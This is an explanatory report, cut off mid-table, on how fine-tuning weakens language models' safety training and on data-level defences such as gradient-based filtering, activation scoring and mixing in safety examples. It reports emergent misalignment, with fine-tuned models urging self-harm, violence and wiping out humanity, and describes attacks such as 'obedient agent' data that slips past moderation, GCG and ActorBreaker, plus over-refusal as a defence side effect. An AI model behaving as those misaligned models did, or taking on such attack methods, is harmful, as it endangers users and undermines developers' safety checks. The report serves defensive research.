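# Preserving a language model's safety during fine-tuning by intervening on data, weights or activations

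## Why does adapting a model weaken its safety, and where can one intervene?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of text. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any document but has no strong tendency to decline dangerous requests. In safety training, the developer then trains the model on sample answers, or rewards it for answers that people or other models preferred, until it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones, a behavior called refusal.

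Many organisations then train the safety-trained model further on their own examples. A law firm may want drafts in its house style, and a bank may want a model that sorts complaints. This further training is called adaptation, or fine-tuning, and the starting model is the safety-trained model before adaptation. Papers also call it the base, reference or aligned model, though "base" often means the pretrained model. Adaptation can weaken the model's refusals and sometimes changes its character more broadly, even when the new examples look harmless. A defender can counter the damage by changing the training data, the updates to the network's weights, or the activations, which are the numbers the network computes for a given input. Researchers have tested these defences almost entirely on open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, so how well they would work on frontier models is mostly unknown.

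### One training example, step by step

Most adaptation is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer collects prompts, writes or gathers a good answer to each, and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets the minimum at 10 examples and recommends starting with 50.

Take a single example. The prompt asks how to clean a window, and the answer begins "Sure, mix some vinegar with water". The trainer runs the text through the model and reads off the probability of each token in the answer. The loss measures how improbable those tokens were:

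$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the weights $\theta$. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the least expected tokens dominate the loss.

The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with other examples. The total change in the weights from the start of training to the end is the weight update, ΔW.

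Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 65,536. B and A are also easy to switch off, and Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that doing so recovers the starting model's predictions without a second copy in memory.

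A layer that used to turn its input h into Wh now computes

$$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h.$$

The extra term appears for every input unless ΔW maps h to zero. The loss doesn't confine it to questions about windows. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, so later layers work from a shifted vector and the probabilities of the next token change. When somebody asks the adapted model how to break into a house, "I cannot" may now be slightly less likely as an opening and "Sure" slightly more likely. The model will then sometimes open with "Sure" and continue from there.

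### How researchers found the problem

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed how large the effect could be. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service) and Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat. To test them, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

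| Data used for adaptation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 passes | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 passes | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions), 1 pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

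The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI and took five gradient steps for Llama. The "obedient agent" examples, which contained no harmful requests or answers, gave the model a new name, had it promise absolute obedience, and showed it carrying out innocent tasks, starting each reply with the same eager phrase.

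Developers use public datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly to make models more helpful. The loss of safety this causes is benign drift, since nobody designed the datasets as attacks. Qi and colleagues found more damage with larger learning rates (bigger training steps) and smaller batches of examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after training on mathematics, code, or SST2, a sentence-sentiment dataset. However, in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), Huang, Hu and colleagues show that a Llama-2 model's safety hardly changed after training on SST2 alone. They had chosen a small learning rate partly because it kept the harm low. Careful training can apparently avoid some benign drift without any special defence, so any test of a defence should include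 it as a baseline.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming after they trained it on insecure code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated wiping out humanity.

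Others have reproduced the result. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment and measured a rise of 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and 13.4 points on a general alignment test. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI added a control in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment. One model, trained on bad advice about cars, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money fast.

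Emergent misalignment also occurs in large open models and proprietary ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models (235 and 397 billion parameters) had lower alignment scores after training on insecure code. Hardly anyone has tested the defences on models this large.

### Three explanations

The oldest explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on a new task overwrites what it learned for an old one. Huang and colleagues found direct evidence of this. They safety-trained a Llama-2 model themselves, so they could measure its loss on the examples that had taught it to refuse. As the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data grew, the model's loss on the refusal examples after fine-tuning rose, and its activations for them moved further from their original values.

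Forgetting can't fully explain the loss of safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the directions in activation space associated with refusal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on ten harmful examples displaced these directions, which the paper describes as a more specific effect than generic forgetting. I think the result from Wang and colleagues is even harder to explain by forgetting. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, a version with no refusal training to forget became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

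Another explanation is that a model's safety depends largely on the first few tokens of its answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they forced the pretrained Llama-2 to begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A pretrained model already continues a refusal as a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening words. Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued it more than half the time.

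This helps explain why the damage happens so quickly. Qi and Panda's group trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the loss and gradient at each token position. Both were largest at the first few tokens, because the opening of a harmful answer is the part to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Attack success, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six. Ordinary instruction data may have a similar but weaker effect, since its answers nearly always start by helping. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which harmless data disrupts the mechanism that routes a harmful request to a refusal.

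But an account of refusals explains little about emergent misalignment, because the user asks something innocent and there is nothing to refuse. The leading idea is that training strengthens a general bad persona. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and linked them to stories about villains and domination in pretraining text.

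A model can learn a whole persona even when a narrow habit of writing bad code would fit the data. One explanation is that the general solution needs a smaller weight update and is more stable, as shown in work by Anna Soligo and others that Kaczér and colleagues cite. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various learning schedules in search of a narrow alternative. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This fits the theory but is only weak evidence that no such alternative exists.

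*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on the persona account, reporting that misalignment depended heavily on superficial properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect largely disappeared when the researchers made the answers similar in length. This is a reason for caution about Wang and colleagues' finding that 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect of insecure code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible causes of benign drift, including safety that depends on a sparse set of weights and an "elastic" pull back towards pretraining. Several of these explanations are probably true at once, and lost refusals and emergent misalignment may well need different remedies.

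### Where a defender can act

A defender can intervene on the data by deleting the window-cleaning example, rewording it, or putting safety examples beside it before it reaches the model. Once the loss has produced a gradient, the defender can intervene on the weights, limiting the gradient's effect by penalising distance from the starting model, freezing some layers, or trimming the weight change ΔW after training.

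Activation interventions change the numbers flowing through the network, usually with a steering vector, which is a direction tied to some trait. A defender can subtract the vector for malice while the adapted model answers users. Preventative steering instead adds the unwanted vector during training and removes it afterwards, so that fitting the data requires less change in the weights toward the trait.

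Many methods involve more than one of data, weights and activations, so this report classifies each method by what it changes, not by the signal it reads. A filter that scores training examples by the activations they produce is a data intervention because it changes the dataset. A penalty on how far activations drift during training is a weight intervention because it acts on the weights through the gradient. Preventative steering counts as an activation intervention even though its lasting effect is in the weights. Huang and colleagues instead classify methods by timing, as does *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Classifying methods by what they change shows what access a defender needs and what an auditor could later inspect.

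### Who is adapting the model

The easiest case is a customer with harmless data. Everyone involved wants the model to stay safe, but a search for harmful content finds nothing to remove. In accidental contamination, some harmful examples have slipped into the dataset, perhaps from old chat logs, and nobody has tried to hide them. The customer may still not notice that the model has become less safe, since Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on the intended task barely changed as the share of harmful data rose.

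A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the data, while the provider controls the training algorithm. The customer can write examples to pass inspection. Neither the moderation tools that Qi and Zeng's group tried nor their GPT-4 judge flagged the "obedient agent" data. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI concluded in a 2024 policy brief that fine-tuning access brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

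Someone who holds the weights can skip the provider's filter, drop the penalty, or turn off the steering. Only protection that the developer built into the weights before release can hinder them, and they can keep training until it fails.

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service, according to its *Deprecations* page. It closed the service to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and since 2 July it has also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, but their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. Microsoft was selling fine-tuning of both OpenAI and open models through its Foundry platform in February 2026. According to the software vendor Tessl, businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude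 through Amazon Bedrock.

Providers check fine-tuning jobs before and after training. The March 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation describes an automatic scan that fails a job if harmful content exceeds a set severity, followed by a test of the trained model for harmful responses before deployment. OpenAI's customers have described similar checks on its forum. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user quotes a message rejecting a training file as unsafe, although OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged none of the entries. Another thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, concerns a dataset that once passed the test after training but later failed it. Such checks can stop an unsafe model from reaching users, but they do not make the adapted model safer, and a well-meaning customer whose job fails has to work out why.

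### Measuring safety and usefulness

Most experiments report an attack success rate. For a set H of harmful requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } H \text{ with an answer judged unsafe}}{|H|}$$

and lower is safer. Papers also use the names "harmfulness rate" and "harmful score" for much the same quantity, even when nobody is attacking. The judge is usually another language model, and its verdicts are less reliable than the decimal places suggest.

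The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It is tempting to treat it as the attack success rate turned upside down, but an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, trained Granite Guardian, an IBM model that screens requests for other systems, on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, yet it complied with none of them. Every output was ambiguous, mostly off-topic and incoherent text. Measured by refusals the model had lost all its safety, and measured by compliance it was perfectly safe. (The test had only 20 prompts.)

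Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A defence can achieve a low attack success rate by over-refusing, so Li and colleagues also count over-refusal as a form of safety drift. Task accuracy measures whether the model learned what the customer wanted. This measure is needed because a defence that blocked all learning would preserve the starting model's safety perfectly.

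Studies of emergent misalignment also score coherence, or whether an answer makes sense as a reply to the question. Domingues and colleagues follow Betley's group in having a judge rate coherence and alignment separately from 0 to 100. They count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Without the coherence condition, a model that training had broken could be mistaken for a misaligned one.

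## Can the examples that damage safety be found and removed?

The simplest data intervention is to delete damaging examples before training starts. A good filter can prevent nearly all the damage from openly harmful text. When the whole dataset looks harmless, the best filters reduce the damage, but the model usually still ends up less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

### What content filters miss

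A content filter reads an example and estimates how harmful the text is. Two common ones are Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation model. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *GradShield* when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They mixed 1,000 dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples, filtered the mixture, and trained the model on what remained.

When the mixture contained blunt answers to harmful requests, attack success was 98% without a filter, 75% after OpenAI's filter and 7% after Llama Guard. When it instead contained the harmless-looking "obedient agent" examples from Qi and colleagues, attack success was 75% without a filter, 29% after OpenAI's filter and 53% after Llama Guard.

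Content filters check the text of an example, but the damage to safety depends on how training on that text changes a particular model. A list of ten party games contains nothing to flag, yet training on it teaches the model to start its response with "1." rather than a refusal.

A low harm score doesn't show that an example is safe to train on. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ranked the examples in the Dolly dataset by Llama Guard's estimated probability of harm and trained Llama 3 on different parts of the ranking. Attacks succeeded 82.5% of the time after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, 66.8% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring, and 37% after training on a random 1,000.

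### Scoring an example by its gradient

The search for harmless-looking data that damages safety began with He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?* They removed openly harmful entries from the Alpaca dataset and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 of the remaining examples. Attacks succeeded 13% of the time when the 100 were chosen at random, 66.5% when they were chosen for gradients similar to those of harmful examples, and 71% when they were chosen for similar activations. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%.

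The gradient method estimates what a single training step on one example would do to the model's loss on another. If the trainer takes a step of size η on example z, the loss on example z′ falls by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle g(z),\, g(z')\rangle,$$

where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and the angle brackets denote a dot product. A positive result means that training on z also makes the answer in z′ more likely. He and colleagues collected ten harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer and with a refusal. They averaged the gradients of each group and scored every candidate by

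$$s(z) = \langle g(z), \bar g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z), \bar g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, and they rescaled the gradients because short examples otherwise dominated the ranking.

An example with two-number vectors shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the first number reflects what harmful answers and refusals have in common, such as the topic, and the second reflects complying rather than refusing. Let the average harmful gradient be (0.8, 0.6) and the average safe gradient be (0.8, −0.6).

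| Example | Gradient | Similarity to harmful | Similarity to safe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| B | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| C | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 |

With a step size of 0.01, training on B lowers the loss on harmful answers and the loss on refusals by 0.008 each, so the difference between them doesn't change. Training on C lowers the loss on harmful answers by 0.006 and raises the loss on refusals by 0.006. Ranking the examples only by similarity to harmful answers would put C last, even though it is the most dangerous of the three.

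Something like this seems to happen in practice. Without the subtraction, the 100 lowest-ranked Alpaca examples did slightly more damage (53.1%) than the 100 highest-ranked (46.6%). With it, the lowest-ranked examples did much less damage (3.8%) than the highest-ranked (66.5%).

Many of the selected examples were lists or arithmetic. To test whether the format was responsible for the damage, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists. Attack success rose from 13% to 55.5%. The questions had not changed, so this is unusually direct evidence of the format's effect.

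The format may also be part of what a customer wants to teach. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples gave 53.4% attack success, compared with 19.4% for the 100 lowest-ranked. But accuracy rose from 18.4% to 21.0% with the highest-ranked examples and to 19.2% with the lowest-ranked. This difference in accuracy is within the noise, so it only weakly suggests that the safest examples taught less.

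### Scoring an example by its activations

Activation methods score an example using the model's internal activations on its text instead of gradients. He and colleagues tried a simple version that compares the final activations of candidates with those of harmful examples. It did best on Alpaca, but its ranking was backwards on GSM8K, where fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 lowest-ranked. Later methods choose the layer and the activation direction more carefully.

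*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) first looks for the layer that most affects refusal. It scales each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counts how many harmless but suspicious-sounding requests the model then refuses. In Llama 3, scaling the 13th layer changed the count most. LARF then averages that layer's activations separately for harmful answers and for refusals, and scores each training example by its similarity to the harmful average minus its similarity to the refusal average.

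DataShield instead measures movement. Zhang and colleagues take 100 harmful requests, average the activations for compliant answers, and subtract the average for refusals. The result is a compliance direction, v. For each training example they compute

$$\text{shift} = \big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v,$$

where h(y′) is the average activation over the dataset's answer and h(y) is the same for the answer the starting model would have given. If the model's own answer sits at 0.2 along the direction and the dataset's answer at 0.9, the shift is 0.7. Generating an answer to every prompt is slow, so in practice they estimate h(y) from the prompt's last token.

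They chose compliance because Llama 3 could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after harmless fine-tuning. The two kinds of request still formed separate groups in its activations, but the activations for harmful requests now lay further along the compliance direction.

Persona vectors allow the same calculation for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this projection difference as a way to flag examples that content filters miss. But a defender has to choose which traits to measure in advance, and would miss a failure outside them. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight trait directions to compare two sets of training data that taught a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model the same seven false facts in different ways. Only sycophancy separated the two sets for every fact, and it was the hardest of the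 traits to interpret as a sign of misalignment.

Training on the worst examples shows that a score can find dangerous data, but a defender needs to know how safe the model is after training on everything that remains. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 10,000 examples from each dataset, removing the 20% that each method ranked riskiest. The table gives attack success on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen to be hard for fine-tuned models.

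| | Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.0% | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| No filtering | 61.8% | 80.5% | 61.8% |
| Gradient score of He and colleagues | 52.0% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| LARF | 39.5% | 50.3% | 34.8% |
| DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% | 26.8% |

DataShield prevented more than half of the damage in two of these cases and just under half in the third. The models trained on filtered data still complied with roughly three to four times as many harmful requests as the starting models. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with randomly chosen examples removed, so some of the benefit may come from training on less data.

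LARF's own removal tests include a random baseline, and their gains are smaller. Li and colleagues removed 2,000 of 10,000 examples from code, medical and maths datasets. For Llama 3, attack success was 22% instead of 28% after training on code, and 18% instead of 18.8% after maths. Task scores hardly changed. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering alone cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

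Both activation methods mostly pick out long, open-ended answers. The 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked as riskiest for Llama 3 averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. DataShield rated brainstorming and general questions as risky, and classification and information extraction as safe. Length could therefore explain part of the methods' success. A customer who wants long, helpful answers would also lose many of the most useful examples if the flagged ones were removed.

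### Training a selector

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns which examples to select instead of using a fixed formula. It gives each example in the customer's dataset an adjustable weight and searches for weights that make a model trained on the weighted data also perform well on a separate set of safe examples.

In principle this takes two copies of the model. The first trains on the safe set and the weighted customer data, while the second trains on the customer data alone. At each step the program compares their losses on an example. If the first copy's loss is higher, say 2.0 against 1.2, the example conflicts with safety and its weight falls. If the first copy's loss is lower, the weight rises. After training, the defender keeps the share of examples with the highest weights.

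To save memory, Shen's group dropped the second copy in its experiments and used only the first copy's loss. The group justifies this by assuming that a large enough model could fit all the customer data almost perfectly, so the second copy's loss would be close to zero. When that assumption fails, the selector will also give lower scores to examples that are merely hard to learn.

SEAL's main test mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones and kept 80% for training. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers to harmful requests with those of a Llama 3 model trained on the full mixture. It preferred the answers of the model trained on SEAL's selection 69.3% of the time, and those of a model trained on a random 80% 56.3% of the time. SEAL had no advantage over random selection on a harmless dataset, where a Llama 2 model trained on SEAL's selection won 52.6% of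 comparisons on harmful requests and one trained on a random selection won 53.5%.

SEAL also did nothing for the blunt harmful answers in the tests by Hu and colleagues, where attack success stayed at 98%.

### SafeTulu: filtering almost a million examples

Most of these experiments used a few thousand examples. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) applied a gradient score to all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular public dataset for turning pretrained models into assistants. Most of the group works at DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in showing that filtering works.

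The SimpleLoRIF method makes gradients small enough to store. It computes them only for the network's last four blocks, uses random projections to shrink each layer's gradient to a 32 by 32 grid, and approximates that grid with two lists of 32 numbers. Dot products between the compressed gradients approximate those between the originals.

The group used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to score each example in Tulu 3 by its similarity to clusters of gradients from 43,469 unsafe answers. They removed the most similar 20% and called the remainder SafeTulu. They then trained four larger models on SafeTulu and attacked them with GCG and ActorBreaker. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. ActorBreaker works towards the harmful request over several innocent-looking turns.

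| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GCG attack success** | | | | |
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by the score of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |
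| **ActorBreaker attack success** | | | | |
| All of Tulu 3 | 43.0% | 42.7% | 47.0% | 41.7% |
| SafeTulu | 36.3% | 39.7% | 43.3% | 37.7% |

The paper's headline result is a relative fall of up to 22% in GCG attack success, from 47.7% to 37.0% on Qwen, or about 11 percentage points. SafeTulu had the lowest attack success rate in every column, and each figure averages three training runs, so the effect is probably real. It is also modest, since ActorBreaker still succeeded more than a third of the time against every model. The tables compare the trained models only with one another, so they don't show how safe each model was before training.

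Filtering did little harm to the models' abilities. On tests of general knowledge, instruction following, maths, code and medicine, most differences from the full dataset were within the noise. Some apparent gains did not depend on which examples were removed. Qwen's instruction-following score rose from 37.2% to 46.1% with SafeTulu, but it also rose to 45.2% with random removal. Over-refusal changed by less than four points in each model, so the models did not become safer by refusing everything.

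The group then looked for patterns in what the filter had removed. In one maths subset, it was 1.7 times as likely as average to remove examples in which a Python program had crashed. Simple requests to "write a Python function" were similarly overrepresented among the examples removed from another subset. The filter also tended to remove word problems solved through a chain of everyday arithmetic and to keep formal algebra and calculus. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they call these patterns suggestive. They have not tested whether removing only one of these types of example, such as the crashed programs, would make a model safer.

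The activation methods LARF and DataShield flag long answers, whereas the examples that SimpleLoRIF removed were clearly shorter than the rest in six of eleven major subsets. Each method improves safety somewhat, but there is no agreed description of a damaging example.

### Can a score trace emergent misalignment?

Insecure code is a harder test because the training examples have little in common with the resulting behavior. Reddy and colleagues took models that others had made misaligned by training them on insecure code. They collected harmful answers from each model and checked whether the gradients of those answers were more similar to the gradients of insecure code than to those of secure code.

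AUC measures how well the scores separate insecure examples from secure ones. It is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The gap makes a large difference in practice. Suppose a dataset is half secure and half insecure code, the scores for each half follow bell curves of equal width, and a defender removes the highest-scoring 20% of examples. With Mistral's AUC, the filter would remove about 37% of the insecure examples and 3% of the secure ones. With Qwen's, it would remove about 25% and 15%, which is not much better than picking at random.

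Even the Mistral result came from a model already trained on the insecure code, too late to prevent the damage. When the group repeated the test on the models from before that training, the AUC fell to 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. A defender who screens data before training would have only this weaker signal. The method looks more useful for investigating a model that has already gone wrong, or perhaps for screening data with a trial copy that the defender trains and then discards.

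Scores can also fail to transfer between models. When the misaligned Qwen model scored the code against harmful answers written by Mistral, the AUC dropped to 0.247, so secure code usually received higher harm scores than insecure code. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the examples with the most influence on emergent misalignment also differed between models. Removing data by influence still worked better than removing it by a rubric for wrongness and assertiveness, although the researchers could not explain what made those examples influential.

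Transfer between models has worked better for ordinary loss of refusals. SafeTulu helped Llama and Olmo models even though the scores came from a small Qwen model. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama 2 led to an attack success rate of 57%, compared with 25.9% for random examples. A plausible reason is that formats such as lists push many models towards compliance, while the link between bad code and a bad persona depends more on the model.

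### Where to draw the line

All these methods rank examples, but someone still has to decide how many to remove. Reddy and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B by varying the share of examples removed and measuring how often GCG attacks succeeded.

| Share removed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 38.0% | 35.0% | 33.7% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| Language-model judge | 38.0% | 36.3% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

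Removing 40% undid the whole benefit. One likely reason is that the filter also deletes examples that teach safety. At the 20% setting it had already removed about 40% of two subsets designed to make models safer, including a plain refusal of a request about illegal pornography. Such a refusal shares its topic with unsafe answers, like example B in the small-vector table. SimpleLoRIF does not subtract similarity to safe answers, which may be why it removes these refusals along with the unsafe answers.

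The best share of data to keep also depends on the dataset. When Shen and colleagues kept only 20% of their mixture, random selection improved safety by 15.2% over training on everything, and SEAL's selections improved it by 14.2% to 14.5%, so the benefit came from training on less data. When they kept 80%, SEAL's selections improved safety by 15.7% to 19.1%, and random selection improved it by 5%.

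Hu and colleagues' method, GradShield, sets a separate cut-off for each fine-tuning job. The provider first trains on the full dataset and tests the model. If it passes, no filtering is necessary. If it fails, the provider scores each example by how far its gradient would push the model from "I" towards "Sure" as the first word of its answer to a harmful request. A program fits either one or two bell curves to the scores and places the cut-off accordingly. The provider retrains on the filtered data, tests again, and moves the cut-off if the model is still unsafe or has become bad at its task. If no cut-off works, the provider rejects the job.

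On contaminated data, filtering cut attack success from 98% to 1% when the mixture contained blunt harmful answers, and from 75% to 1% when it contained the "obedient agent" examples. When half the dataset was harmful, attack success was 26% after one round of filtering and 1% after a second. When 90% was harmful, it was still 25% after two rounds.

The procedure relies on a trustworthy safety test, and Hu's group does not consider data designed to fool such a test. It also suits datasets in which the harmful examples form a distinct group. The main experiments all used data to which such a group had been added, so they provide little evidence about benign drift, where many ordinary examples may each do slight damage. *Concept Influence* (2026) found that even within a deliberately bad dataset, some examples caused more misalignment than others. If harm varies by degree across the data, there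 may be no clear threshold for deciding which examples to remove.

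## Can added or reworded examples protect safety?

A defender who can't tell which training examples make the model unsafe can keep them all and try to counteract the harm, either by adding examples of good behavior or by changing the prompts attached to the existing examples. Both approaches can remove nearly all misbehavior on standard tests, but models that pass those tests sometimes still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data.

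### Mixing in safety examples

The oldest method of this kind adds refusals of harmful requests to the customer's dataset. Federico Bianchi and colleagues studied it in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024). The task data makes the model more likely to open with "Sure" and the refusals make it more likely to open with "I cannot", so the trained weights have to fit both kinds of example.

Adding too many refusals to the training data causes over-refusal because nothing in the loss limits refusals to harmful requests. If the data contains few harmless questions worded like harmful ones, refusing whenever the word "kill" appears fits the data as well as judging what the user wants. Bianchi's group found that models with too much safety training refused safe questions that resembled unsafe ones.

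Against emergent misalignment, a defender can add ordinary helpful answers instead. Kaczér and colleagues took theirs from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and spread them evenly through four datasets of insecure code or bad advice. They tried additions of between 1% and 50%. (Lisa, which works on the weights, instead alternates between safety training and task training.)

A 5% addition of randomly chosen examples removed most of the misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but larger additions made its answers less coherent. Kaczér's group therefore looked for a better way to choose the examples.

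### Choosing examples by loss gap

Their method, Interleaving++, looks for answers that a misaligned model would find surprising and an aligned model would not. The defender first makes several models misaligned on purpose, using data other than the customer's. Each candidate example d then gets the score

$$s(d) = \frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon},$$

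where L is the average loss per token of the answer, the bar denotes an average over the misaligned models, and ε is a small constant.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the candidate is an honest answer about debt. If the misaligned models have an average loss of 2.4 and the aligned model has a loss of 1.2, the score is 1.2/1.3, or 0.92. A misaligned persona predicts this answer poorly, so training on it pushes the model away from that persona. If the misaligned models' average loss is only 1.3, the score is 0.1/1.3, or 0.08. Both kinds of model are then about equally likely to write the answer, so training on it does little to favor one persona over the other.

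The constant matters for short, easy answers. With losses of 0.10 and 0.02, it lowers the score from 4 to 0.67. A score of 4 would be well above that of the honest answer about debt.

Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals led to more incoherent answers to general questions, so Kaczér's group dropped every answer that had a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" in its first ten words. They did not measure over-refusal, so it is unclear whether the filter also prevents it.

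The table shows the share of misaligned and incoherent answers after they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on bad legal advice.

| Data added | Random: misaligned | Random: incoherent | Interleaving++: misaligned | Interleaving++: incoherent |
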